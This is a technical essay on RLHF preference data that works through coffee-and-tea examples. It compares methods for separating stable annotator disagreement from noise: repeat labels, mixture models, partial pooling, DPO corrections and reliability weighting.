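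Individual flip rates are also imprecise. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest having each annotator repeat 5% to 8% of her items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. For five annotators who label 2,000 items each, a 5% repeat rate adds 500 labels, or $250 to a $5,000 budget. This is a cheap and useful way to estimate a group's flip rate. With only 20 repeats, though, about 9% of people with a true flip rate of 20% would flip on seven or more by chance, and a 35% cutoff would exclude them. Given the survey findings on memory, the advised gap of at least 20 other items between repeats within a session is also probably too short.

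Fleisig and colleagues describe the same tension between removing careless work and keeping minority views, and cite interviews in which practitioners could not tell minority opinions from noise. One remedy they discuss is testing annotators on items that nobody could reasonably disagree about. For preference labels, such an item could pair a sensible answer with one that only repeats the prompt. Choosing the second answer is evidence of carelessness, whereas switching between coffee and tea is not.

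### Would a better noise model be enough?

Existing methods can arguably accommodate all this already, since a Bradley–Terry model can include parameters for each annotator and a multilevel reward model can include effects for each item. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such extensions exist but argue that they don't make the four categories redundant. A response from someone with no opinion contains no information about values, while a constructed preference contains some as long as the wording stays fixed. Putting both on a single scale of noise hides that difference. They add that inconsistency in their data leans toward permissive judgments, which standard noise models handle badly.

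Their first reply is persuasive about the remedy, because no parameter can fix an instruction that half the annotators misunderstood. It is weaker as an argument about modeling, because a model could include one group that chooses at random and another whose choices depend on wording. That model would need data that distinguish the groups, such as exact repeats, reworded repeats and a "no preference" option. A developer who has collected those data can use both a richer noise model and the four categories. The second reply depends on the inconsistency ratio, so it deserves little weight until someone confirms the permissive lean with real repeats.

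Inattention doesn't fully explain why annotators are inconsistent. Inconsistencies remain among people who pass attention checks, and they vary with the content and wording of the prompt. Whether an annotator is careless or has no clear preference doesn't affect τ, but it does affect what to do next. Better pay or more time might reduce carelessness, but neither would give anyone an opinion about two equally friendly greetings.

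## What can be learned when nobody was asked twice?

Most preference datasets contain no repeat pairs, and the annotators have often left by the time a developer wants to know why their labels split. The developer can still learn something from such data, but every method relies on an assumption in place of the missing second label.

| What the developer has | What it can reveal | What the developer must assume |
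|---|---|---|
| Each annotator's labels on many different questions | Tastes that carry over from one question to another | Momentary errors on different questions are unrelated |
| Each annotator's group | Disagreement between groups | People in a group want the same thing |
| Rankings of three or more answers | Hidden types of people | How each type's choices fluctuate |
| Anonymous choices only | Hidden types, in favorable cases | How choices fluctuate, and usually how many types exist |
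| Annotators' reasons, and their later review of them | Labels that annotators take back | A label that its author stands by reflects a real view |

### The same people on the same side

Suppose the hundred annotators who split 60–40 between coffee and tea also compared two answers to a prompt about what to drink after lunch. One answer recommends espresso and the other mint tea, and their labels split 60–40 again. Nobody labeled either pair twice, but the dataset records who gave each label.

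| | Espresso | Mint tea | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Tea | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

If both splits were pure noise, about 36 people would choose coffee and espresso and about 16 would choose the two teas, so about 52 would take the same side twice. Here 76 did. With labels coded +1 and −1, the average product of a person's two labels is 0.76 − 0.24 = 0.52. Subtracting the product of the two mean labels, 0.2 × 0.2, leaves a covariance of 0.48.

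For a repeat pair this covariance would equal τ. For two different questions it gives only a lower limit, because it can't exceed √(τ₁τ₂), where τ₁ and τ₂ are the stable disagreement on each question. If τ₁ and τ₂ are about equal, each is at least 0.48, half the maximum of 0.96. Even if τ₂ were at that maximum, τ₁ would have to be at least 0.24.

Uncorrelated answers would not show that the splits were noise. If the table had shown 36, 24, 24 and 16, people could still have had firm tastes in morning drinks that were unrelated to their firm tastes in afternoon ones. This method can't detect a taste that applies to only one pair of answers.

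A person's mood can also affect several labels in a row. Someone who is sleepy may choose both coffee and espresso within five minutes, and neither the next day. If the labels are dated, a developer can guard against this by comparing each person's labels from different days.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators by how much they agree, in order to model their perspectives on subjective language tasks. But noise can also make annotators appear to fall into camps. Suppose a hundred annotators answer the same ten questions, and each independently has a 60% chance of choosing the more popular answer to each question. About 350 of the 4,950 possible pairs, or 7%, would agree on eight or more questions. Before treating such groups as real, a developer should form them from half of the questions and check that they still disagree on the other half.

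### Groups known in advance

Sometimes the dataset records something about the annotators, such as age or occupation. Suppose 60 of the hundred annotators work at night and 40 by day. If 55 of the night workers choose coffee and 35 of the day workers choose tea, the split is still 60–40, but working hours explain most of it.

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) turns this idea into a statistical model. In earlier models such as MACE, each question has one true label, which careless annotators miss, so all 40 tea labels in the drinks example would count as errors. NUTMEG has one true label per question for each group. Each annotator has a competence, the probability that she gives her group's label, and otherwise she answers from habit, regardless of the question. The fitting procedure searches for the group labels, competences and habits that make the recorded labels most probable. For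 the drinks, the group labels would be coffee for the night workers and tea for the day workers, and only ten labels would count as errors.

Ivey and colleagues first tested this on 150 simulated annotators, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority, with five labels on each of 500 items. As they raised the share of items that divided the groups, the older methods became worse at recovering the minority's opinion, while NUTMEG recovered most of it. Its estimates of annotator competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, which scores careful minority annotators as careless.

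NUTMEG had two weaknesses in simulations. When the groups actually agreed on nearly everything, it overestimated how often they disagreed, so some of the disagreement it finds in a dataset may be noise. It also needs many labels per item to infer a small group's opinions accurately. In a second simulation, the groups disagreed on 20% of items, and the minority made up a tenth of annotators. With five labels per item, NUTMEG inferred the minority's opinion correctly 72% of the time. Using the majority's label would have been right about 80% of the time, since the groups agreed on that many items. NUTMEG needed nine labels per item to beat that, and reached 89% with fifteen.

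With real annotators the results were mixed. Ivey and colleagues cleaned a set of politeness and offensiveness ratings, trained classifiers on them, and predicted how other annotators from each group would label. On politeness, NUTMEG beat the alternatives when they grouped people by age, education or gender, but not by race. On offensiveness it made no significant difference. They suspect that disagreement about offensiveness doesn't follow the groups, since whether friendly swearing is offensive depends on the person. Neither task involved choosing between a chatbot's answers.

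NUTMEG's assumption that each group has one opinion matters a great deal for questions of taste. Suppose 60 night workers and 40 day workers choose between coffee and tea, 60% of each group choose coffee, and everyone would choose the same way again. NUTMEG would infer that both groups prefer coffee and treat the 40 tea drinkers as careless. It can separate disagreement between groups from other variation, but it cannot distinguish firm disagreement within a group from carelessness.

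### Two labels from one unnamed person

If labels are anonymous, a developer can't recover even the average strength of people's preferences. The 60% share for coffee could come from a hundred people who each choose it 60% of the time, which is a Bradley–Terry score gap of 0.405. It could also come from a population in which 75% of people choose coffee 80% of the time, a gap of 1.386, and 25% choose it 0.1% of the time, a gap of −6.907. In the second case the average gap is 0.75 × 1.386 − 0.25 × 6.907 = −0.687, so tea has the higher average score.

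Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that comparisons alone can't always reveal the order of the average values. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali and colleagues extend this result to any smooth rule that connects scores to choices, as long as people fall into two or more types. The example also treats consistent preferences as strong ones, although people can consistently choose an answer they only slightly prefer.

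Shirali and colleagues propose a remedy that needs little information about annotators. The developer must know which pairs of labels came from the same person, usually on two different questions, but not who that person was. The researchers train a model on these linked labels to predict how likely one person is to give a particular pair of answers to two questions. Then they give the model the same question twice.

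Suppose it predicts that a person would choose coffee both times with probability 0.5, and coffee then tea with probability 0.1. The variance across people in the chance of choosing coffee is then

0.5 − (0.5 + 0.1)² = 0.14.

Since m is 2p − 1, τ is four times this, or 0.56, the same figure that a 20% flip rate gave earlier. The method is in effect the repeat test with a prediction in place of the second answer. If the training data contains no repeats, that prediction is extrapolated from people's answers to similar questions, so it will probably miss a taste that concerns only this pair of answers.

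Shirali and colleagues use the variance to correct direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the labels without a separate reward model. When people's gaps vary, the share of choices is closer to 50% than the average gap alone would suggest, and the difference is roughly proportional to the variance. By this approximation, if gaps have a variance of 1 across people, a 60% share corresponds to an average gap of about 0.53, rather than the 0.405 it would imply if everyone had the same gap.

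The approximation holds only for modest differences. In the population where a quarter of people almost never choose coffee, it predicts a coffee share of 81% when the true share is 60%. Shirali and colleagues tested the correction in a small artificial setting with forty prompts, forty answers and three types of user. The correction moved the trained model closer to the one with the best average score.

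They also ask what a developer could do with much richer data, in which someone of every type labels every pair. Suppose there are two equally common types, with gaps of 2 and −1 between coffee and tea. A labeler of each type will both choose coffee 23.7% of the time and both choose tea 8.7% of the time. The ratio of these percentages is 2.72, and its natural logarithm is 1, the sum of the two gaps. A developer can therefore recover the average gap of 0.5 from the labels on which the types agree.

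The drawback is that the method ignores the other 68% of the data. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any direct training method of this kind that converges on the right answer must discard every disagreement. If five types each chose at even odds, they would all agree only 6% of the time.

In an experiment with Llama-3-8B and three simulated types, who preferred long, short and medium-length text, this method raised a reward model's agreement with the true average preference from 89.6% to 93.9%. However, to build the training set, the researchers redrew the labels on each pair until all three types agreed, which would be expensive with real people. They suggest that training a reward model for each type and averaging the scores may be more practical.

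### Ranking three answers

A developer can also learn more from a single sitting by asking each annotator to rank several options instead of choosing between two. Suppose half of the annotators rank the drinks coffee, tea, juice, and the other half rank them juice, tea, coffee. In a second population, half rank them tea, coffee, juice, and the other half rank them juice, coffee, tea. Every pair of drinks splits 50–50 in both populations, so anonymous choices between two drinks can't distinguish them. One ranking per person can, because everyone in the first population puts tea in the middle and everyone in the second puts coffee there.

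A ranking helps because it links several choices by the same person. A ranking of coffee, then tea, then juice shows that one person preferred coffee to tea and tea to juice, whereas separate anonymous labels on those pairs could come from different people.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis develop this point in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (2025). *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes their argument as one about what a ballot elicits. When hidden groups want different things, two-way choices mix the groups' preferences, and nobody can separate them without further structure, so the developer needs three-way or otherwise richer feedback. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, state more formally that pairwise choices cannot identify the distribution of hidden preferences and that rankings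 of at least three answers are necessary.

The training method that goes with this result uses expectation–maximization (EM), a standard procedure for data with hidden groups. It starts from a guess about the types, for example that two types are equally common and that one chooses coffee 90% of the time and the other 20%. Under that guess, a coffee label came from the first type with probability 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2) = 82%. EM divides every label between the types in this way, retrains a language model for each type on its share, updates the sizes of the types, and repeats until little changes. The developer ends up with one model per type, which is what personalization needs. Shirali and colleagues object that EM is complex, that it isn't guaranteed to find the right answer, and that identifying the types requires additional assumptions.

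Suppose everyone ranks the drinks coffee, tea, juice when tired and juice, tea, coffee when rested, and that people are tired half the time. Their rankings would look exactly like those of the first population, which consisted of two fixed camps, even though everyone is alike. To identify types from rankings, a developer has to rule out moods that shift all of a person's answers together, usually by assuming that the momentary noise on each answer is independent of the noise on the others. Rankings are much more informative than pairs, but a developer still has to ask the same person again to learn whether they would give the same ranking next week.

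A dataset that began as rankings also loses this advantage if someone splits it into separate pairs without recording which pairs belong together.

### Letting a model of the noise do the work

If the data contain only anonymous two-way choices, the developer has to rely on assumptions alone. The usual assumption is a mixture of Bradley–Terry models, in which each type of person has its own scores and chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula. The average of two Bradley–Terry curves is generally not a Bradley–Terry curve, so the pooled shares will not quite fit any single set of scores, and the developer can learn something about the types from the misfit.

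Whether the data can separate disagreement from inconsistency depends on how many answers people have compared. With two types of people and n answers, there are 2(n − 1) unknown score gaps plus the unknown size of the first type, while the data has one preference share for each pair of answers.

| Answers compared | Shares in the data | Unknowns with two types |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 |
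| 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 5 | 10 | 9 |

The shares outnumber the unknowns only when there are at least five answers. Having more equations than unknowns doesn't prove that there is only one solution, but Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) use algebraic geometry in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* to show that there almost always is. With five or more answers, the exact shares determine both types' scores and sizes, though not which type comes first. The only exceptions are special cases that randomly chosen scores would never produce.

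A preference dataset rarely includes labels on all ten pairs of five answers to the same prompt, and it never gives exact shares. The misfit can also be small. Suppose two types of people are equally common. The first scores coffee 1.2 above tea and tea 1.2 above juice, and the second ranks the drinks in the opposite order with gaps of 0.4. Coffee beats tea and tea beats juice 58.5% of the time each, and coffee beats juice 61.3% of the time. A single set of scores fitted to the first two shares predicts 66.5% for the third.

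Detecting this five-point difference with the usual reliability takes about 1,900 labels on each of the three pairs, and it would show only that something is wrong with the single set of scores. Asking roughly 50 people twice to choose between coffee and juice would be enough to detect the stable disagreement directly.

The assumption about noise also can't be tested with the same data. If a hundred identical people each chose with probabilities of 58.5%, 58.5% and 61.3%, the shares would be the same and τ would be zero. That follows from the theorem of Saravanan and colleagues described earlier. Fitting a mixture model would produce two types that don't exist, because the model can fit choices that break the Bradley–Terry rule only by assuming more than one type.

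Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, simulate two annotators who compare coffees served at different temperatures. One loves iced coffee and gives 40% of the labels, and the other loves hot coffee and gives 60%. The dataset doesn't record who gave which label. A model that assumes a single annotator learns to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither likes. A model that correctly assumes two annotators, each with their own preferences, recovers both tastes and their proportions.

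Dumoulin and colleagues' two-annotator approach worked for coffee under favorable conditions. The answers differed only in temperature, the simulated annotators followed the assumed choice rule exactly, and the researchers had 32,768 comparisons and told the model how many annotators there were. When they simulated annotators who preferred short or long sentences and trained a language model on the mixed labels, the two-annotator approach failed, and the standard method produced medium-length sentences much more often than a model of either annotator did. They call discovering annotator groups a difficult open problem and recommend recording annotator identities or characteristics that predict people's tastes.

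Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to real preference data in *MiCRo*. They train several reward models at once on anonymous two-way labels, with weights that depend on the prompt, and later adjust the weights using a few examples with more context about what the user wants. This can be useful for personalization whatever the reward models represent, but it isn't good evidence that the annotators fall into groups. The researchers choose the number of models by hand and add a term to the training objective that pushes the weights toward being equal, so the method tends to use all of the models even if one would do. Also, in two of their three training sets, the conflicting labels come from different rating criteria, such as helpfulness and verbosity, and they kept only pairs for which the criteria gave conflicting labels. A reward model trained on those labels may represent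 a criterion rather than a kind of person.

### A spread is not yet a disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which leaves out the types. Their reward model estimates a distribution of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide distribution is a sign that hidden context, meaning something other than the prompt and the answer, is affecting the labels.

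Suppose that 99.8% of annotators choose juice over water, 60% choose coffee over water, and 60% choose juice over coffee. Giving each drink a single score cannot fit these results, because the two 60% shares would imply about 69% for juice over water. Thurstone's equation fits if coffee has an average value of 1 with a standard deviation of 4, while water has an average of 0 and juice an average of 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Coffee's standard deviation is large because its results are close to even against both water and juice.

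The labels would look like this whether some people loved coffee and others hated it, everyone's appetite for coffee changed from day to day, or the coffee answer was so vague that annotators read it differently each time. Fitting a better model to the same anonymous data can't separate these causes.

A developer who can collect only a few hundred repeat pairs could still use the estimate to choose them, focusing on answers with a wide spread, where the cause of the split matters most. But a developer who treated the spread as a measure of how much people disagree would end up personalizing answers for people who are merely inconsistent.

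### Asking annotators to check their reasons

If the annotators are still available, a developer can ask them to review what they wrote. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) did this in *VARIERR NLI* to separate mistakes from human label variation, meaning different labels that people give for valid reasons. Their study is evidently the one Chew and colleagues analyzed, in which four annotators explained their labels for 500 reasoning problems and later judged everyone's explanations, including their own. A label counts as an error if the annotator who gave it no longer accepts any explanation for it.

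One problem says that a newspaper price might be "as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece" and asks whether it follows that prices can be as much as $5. One annotator first said that it does, but rejected that label in the second round, as did the other three. The first answer was presumably a misreading. Another annotator first said that the two statements contradict each other, then rejected that label in the second round, although two colleagues accepted it.

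Annotators confirmed 1,712 of their 1,933 explained labels, or 88.6%. Once the researchers removed the errors, the average number of different labels per problem fell from 1.76 to 1.50, so about a third of the excess over one label per problem disappeared. Agreement between annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.35 to 0.50. These problems came from a collection that the researchers knew to be contentious, so the proportions may not apply to ordinary data.

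This review differs from a repeat pair in ways that could bias it in either direction. Someone who sees a sentence she wrote may approve it because it is familiar, so a slip counts as valid variation. Someone who reads three colleagues' arguments against her view may drop it even if she had good reason to hold it, so a real difference counts as an error. The second annotator in the newspaper example may have corrected himself or given in to his colleagues.

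For preference labels, the value of a review depends on the kind of question. In the earlier example of two proofs, only one annotator in five notices the mistake. Once the others read that annotator's explanation, they can see the mistake too, and most would probably withdraw their labels. The review would turn a 60–40 split into near agreement. Showing annotators the same pair again would not do this, because people who missed the mistake the first time often miss it again.

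A person who chose tea "because it won't keep me awake" will still find that reason sensible a month later, even if she would then choose coffee. Someone who chooses each drink half the time could endorse good reasons for both. The review would therefore remove misreadings and careless clicks but keep nearly all the ordinary fluctuation in taste, which the developer might mistake for stable disagreement.

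The review also takes a lot of time. Each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tried to find the errors automatically, which would help when the annotators can no longer be reached. Existing error-detection methods did much worse than people at identifying the labels that annotators later rejected, and GPT-4, the best system they tested, also did worse than people. Newer models may do better, but judging whether a label is defensible doesn't show whether the person who gave it would choose the same way again.

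## What should be done with a split that is part disagreement and part noise?

The repeat labels in the coffee example fit a population in which 62.9% of people stably prefer coffee, 37.1% stably prefer tea, and each person picks the wrong drink 11.3% of the time. If a model always recommends coffee to these people, 62.9% of them get the drink they prefer. If it matches the split by recommending coffee 60% of the time and tea 40% of the time, the share falls to 0.6 × 62.9% + 0.4 × 37.1% = 52.6%. If it asks each user once and follows her answer, the share is 88.7%. If it asks her on three separate occasions and follows the majority, the share rises to 96.5%, because the majority is wrong only if she picks the wrong drink at least twice.

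If the split is pure noise, with everyone choosing coffee six times in ten, personalizing from one label does no better than matching.

| Rule | Two camps that sometimes slip | Pure noise |
|---|---|---|
| Always coffee | 62.9% | 100% |
| Match the 60–40 split | 52.6% | 60% |
| Follow one label from the user | 88.7% | 60% |
| Follow two labels if they agree, otherwise recommend coffee | 91.3% | 84% |
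| Follow the majority of three labels | 96.5% | 64.8% |

The table shows the share of users who get the drink they stably prefer. The fourth rule is not the best in either column, but it does reasonably well in both because it uses the group's preference when the user's own labels conflict.

### How far to trust one person's labels

Statisticians call this kind of compromise partial pooling. It estimates a person's average label m as

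estimate = ω · (her average label) + (1 − ω) · (the group's average label)

with the weight

ω = τ / (τ + s/n).

Here n is the number of labels she has given, and s is the variance of one person's labels around her own average. For repeats of a single pair, s is twice the flip rate, or 0.40 in the example. The weight on her own labels grows with stable disagreement and with n.

After one label, the weight on her own choice, ω, is 0.56/0.96 = 0.58. If she chose tea, the estimate is 0.58 × (−1) + 0.42 × 0.2 = −0.5. This means a 25% chance that she chooses coffee next time, which matches the repeat table, where 10 of the 40 people who first chose tea switched to coffee. The model should therefore recommend tea to her. If the split were pure noise, τ and ω would be zero, and the estimate would stay at 0.2 whatever she had chosen.

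Between these cases, one tea label should change the recommendation if a person who chose tea is more likely than not to choose it again. This happens when the flip rate is below the minority's share of the labels. On a 60–40 split, the flip rate must be below 40%, so τ must be above 0.16. On a 75–25 split, the flip rate must be below 25%, so τ must be above 0.25. When τ is lower, the model needs more evidence. If τ were 0.08 on the 60–40 split, the model would need three tea labels in a row before recommending tea.

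*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) applied partial pooling to the scores in PRISM. It gave each of 1,394 participants a personal offset, since some people score everything high, and a personal slope for how strongly their scores rise with the reward model's. On the 100-point scale, predictions of new scores were off by 25.5 points with one offset and slope for everybody, 23.7 with a separate fit for each person, and 23.3 with partial pooling. Partial pooling did worse than the common fit with about three ratings per person and better with five or more, while the separate fits needed about 20 to match the common fit.

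Most of that gain comes from the offsets, however, since pooling them alone cut the error by 7.5%, compared with 8.6% for the full method. Someone who scores both drinks ten points higher than her neighbors still prefers the same drink they do. The method also leaves each person's order of answers unchanged as long as her slope is positive, so it predicted the winners of pairs correctly 68.3% of the time, the same as the common fit. It corrects for how people use a scale, which matters for training on scores, but it can't identify the people who prefer tea.

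Raj reports that the method, which pulls scores toward the average, helped 71.9% of raters and hurt 28.1%. It has the strongest effect on people with few ratings, and if those people come mainly from underrepresented groups, their scores move toward the majority's. Raj recommends checking minority raters separately when unusual preferences matter to the decision.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) address a closer counterpart to the drinks problem in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. Their reward model has a shared part and a personal deviation for each user, with a penalty that keeps the deviations small unless the labels support them. They fitted it to choices in PRISM and in Community Alignment, a dataset with participants in five countries.

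The personal deviations added nothing reliable. On Community Alignment, setting all of them to zero changed accuracy on unseen pairs by less than a tenth of a percentage point, even though the typical user had 225 pairs. For 60 new users, adapting the model to five labels each made predictions 1.2 points worse than those from the shared part alone. The method did find personal tastes that the researchers had planted. When they gave two groups of users in PRISM's data opposite artificial preferences, accuracy rose from 54% to about 83%.

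People's tastes may still differ. Eldagla and colleagues say their method could miss preferences that are weaker or take a different form. It gives each user one fixed set of leanings across all prompts, but someone may firmly want tea and firmly want short emails without either preference predicting the other. So even if asking about coffee twice revealed a large τ, a developer might not be able to predict a user's drink from her other labels. The 88.7% in the table is for a developer who already has the user's label on the coffee question.

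### Ask, personalize or denoise

Saravanan and colleagues propose a rule for each question based on α and τ, two quantities that anonymous labels hide. If α, the no-preference share, exceeds a threshold, the developer should query further or abstain. Otherwise, if τ exceeds its own threshold, the developer should personalize. If both are low, the developer should "denoise", treating the disagreement as noise and training toward the answer that the group prefers.

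They tested the rule on 360 simulated questions with both thresholds at 0.15.

| Correct action | τ | α | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoise | 0.02 | 0.02 | 120 |
| Personalize | 0.35 | 0.02 | 120 |
| Query or abstain | 0.02 | 0.35 | 120 |

Each group of 120 questions had the same set of splits, so the splits gave no clue to the right action. Every question had 512 anonymous labels, between 2 and 64 repeat pairs, and an equal number of labels with a "no preference" option.

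Anonymous labels alone gave the right action a third of the time. The researchers set that result in advance by having the labels-only rule always denoise, but no other rule could beat a third on average when the splits are identical. With repeats alone, they could identify the questions to personalize but couldn't distinguish indifference from noise. The "no preference" option alone let them identify indifference, but not separate the questions to personalize from the noisy ones. They needed both to recover all three actions.

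The test still made mistakes when there were few repeats. By a normal approximation, a developer with 16 repeat pairs per question would personalize roughly 30% of the questions that call for denoising, and one with 64 would still personalize about 15%. The paper also gives a guarantee of getting every question right with 95% confidence, which would require about 20,000 repeat pairs per question for this test. Like the earlier guarantee for τ, however, it is very conservative.

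The thresholds matter as much as the sample. The researchers chose a threshold of 0.15 for τ without deriving it from the cost of a wrong decision. For a 60–40 split, this happens to be close to 0.16, the point at which one label from a user becomes worth following. For a 75–25 split, that point is 0.25. If τ were 0.20 for such a split, the rule would recommend personalizing even though 55% of the people who chose the minority answer once would switch the next time. A developer who plans to personalize from one label should therefore raise the threshold for more lopsided splits. A developer who can collect several labels per user can lower it.

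Checking α first can also produce an odd decision. In the earlier population where 20% of people always choose coffee and 80% have no preference, α is 0.8, so the developer would query or abstain. But nobody prefers tea, so recommending coffee would satisfy everyone. When α is high because many people don't mind which answer they get, that is often a reason to give the answer the others want. Asking is more useful when people withhold a preference because the prompt is unclear. Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge that α doesn't distinguish between ties, refusals and answers that people can't compare.

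### What the rule leaves out

Neither α nor τ measures how much people care. With a threshold of 0.15, the rule can never recommend personalizing for a minority smaller than about 4%, because τ can't reach 0.15 when the split is that lopsided. If 3% of people always choose tea because caffeine makes them ill, the rule discards their labels as noise, however much a wrong recommendation would harm them.

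The time people take to choose may indicate how strong their preferences are. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence for one option or the other builds up until it reaches a boundary, so people with strong preferences tend to decide faster. If all annotators have the same boundary, their choices and response times together are enough to estimate the average preference of a mixed, anonymous group, which can't be estimated from choices alone. But some annotators may be more cautious than others, as the paper notes, and would then have a higher boundary. With long chatbot answers, much of the time also goes to reading, so a slow reader could be mistaken for someone with a weak preference.

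Asking a user what she wants can also bother her. Suppose each question about drinks bothers her as much as one wrong recommendation. In the population of two camps, asking once raises the chance of recommending the right drink from 62.9% to 88.7%, which makes up for the bother after about four conversations. Two more questions raise the chance to 96.5%, but it takes about 26 conversations for that gain to make up for the extra bother. For someone who asks for a drink once and never returns, it is better to recommend coffee or mention both drinks.

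The rule also treats every lasting disagreement as a reason to personalize, even one about facts or what the question means. Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge that τ doesn't settle whether a disagreement deserves respect, so the developer has to decide which topics suit personalization before applying any threshold.

The rule's three actions don't include matching. This does little harm when the model gives an individual user a single answer, since matching comes last in the two-camp column of the table. But the rule doesn't cover cases where preferences clearly differ and the developer can't identify the user. If the model can offer several answers, some variety helps. Two draws from a 60–40 mixture would include the right drink for 77% of the two-camp population.

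### Treating disagreement as unreliability

A quite different approach is to assume that every pair has one true preference and that annotators who depart from it are less reliable. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) uses this approach in a method called Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO).

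RGPO first converts each label into a vote for one answer, a vote for the other, or a tie. It then estimates how often each annotator gives each kind of vote when the true label is one answer, the other, or a tie. It does this with expectation–maximization, which here alternates between inferring the true labels and estimating each annotator's accuracy, so that accurate annotators' votes get more weight. An annotator's reliability score is her average accuracy over the three possible true labels. RGPO then takes the most probable true label for each pair and discards the pairs where that label is a tie.

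The second step weights each remaining pair in training by how strongly the reliable annotators agree. For four equally reliable annotators, the published formula gives a weight of 0.88 to a unanimous vote, 0.59 to a 3–1 vote and 0.50 to a 2–2 vote. An evenly split pair therefore keeps more than half the influence of a unanimous one. The first step matters more for a minority, because it decides which answer the model learns to prefer.

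Huang and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref and on a version of HelpSteer2 that keeps the individual annotations. They trained two open language models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with DPO and two of its variants. The table gives the DPO results as win rates, corrected for answer length, against an older GPT-4 model on the automatic benchmark AlpacaEval 2.

| Labels and model | Before training | DPO | DPO with RGPO |
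|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, Llama | 30.3% | 35.6% | 38.3% |
| MultiPref, Qwen | 49.1% | 50.8% | 52.0% |
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 30.3% | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| HelpSteer2, Qwen | 49.1% | 44.3% | 46.4% |

RGPO raised the AlpacaEval win rate in all 12 combinations of dataset, model and training method, and the researchers mark eight of the gains as statistically significant. On a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, it helped in ten of the 12. The largest gains came where ordinary training had gone badly wrong. On HelpSteer2, though, Qwen's AlpacaEval win rate was higher before training than after any of the three methods, with or without RGPO.

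Most of the gain seems to come from the estimation step. With DPO on MultiPref, Llama scored 35.8% without this step, almost no better than with ordinary DPO, and 37.5% without the weights. The estimation step also discards many more pairs as ties than a simple vote does, 29% instead of 12% on MultiPref and 32% instead of 12% on HelpSteer2. These figures are good evidence that RGPO produces a better single model by the standard of these benchmarks. They don't show how the model serves users whose tastes differ from that standard, because the benchmarks compare answers without taking into account which user they are for.

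On HelpSteer2, it is also unclear whose reliability the method measures, because the dataset doesn't identify its annotators. Huang and colleagues instead treat each position in the list of annotations as one person. They find systematic differences between the positions, such as higher average scores in some, and acknowledge that the substitution may add noise. But a position's reliability score can't show whether a particular person is careless or has unusual tastes.

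RGPO's assumption makes sense for questions with a right answer. If an annotator keeps missing errors in proofs, their labels on proofs should count for less. Huang and colleagues say their latent preference is a statistical summary and isn't meant to force one objectively correct answer. But the method scores people by their agreement with that summary, which is a problem when a minority consistently disagrees with it.

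Suppose coffee drinkers and tea drinkers want opposite answers on a quarter of all questions and the same answer on the rest, and everyone mistakenly picks the answer they don't want 11.3% of the time. Once the method treats the coffee drinkers' answers as the true ones, it rates coffee drinkers as 89% accurate. It rates tea drinkers as 69% accurate, the average of 89% on the shared questions and 11% on the disputed ones. In a simplified version with two possible labels, a coffee drinker's vote then multiplies the odds by 0.887/0.113 = 7.9, and a tea drinker's by 0.694/0.306 = 2.3. Two tea votes multiply the odds by only 5.1, so one coffee drinker outvotes two tea drinkers. Tea drinkers can therefore lose even on pairs where they are the majority of the annotators, and a language model trained on the inferred labels will predict that nearly everyone wants coffee.

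Repeat labels would reveal the mistake. A careless annotator who slips 31% of the time on every question also looks 69% accurate, but she flips on 43% of repeat pairs, while a tea drinker flips on only 20%. With 20 repeats each, she would flip about eight or nine times and the tea drinker about four, which is enough to tell most such annotators apart. A developer could then use RGPO to reduce the influence of careless annotators and keep the consistent tea drinkers' labels for a model that can recommend tea.
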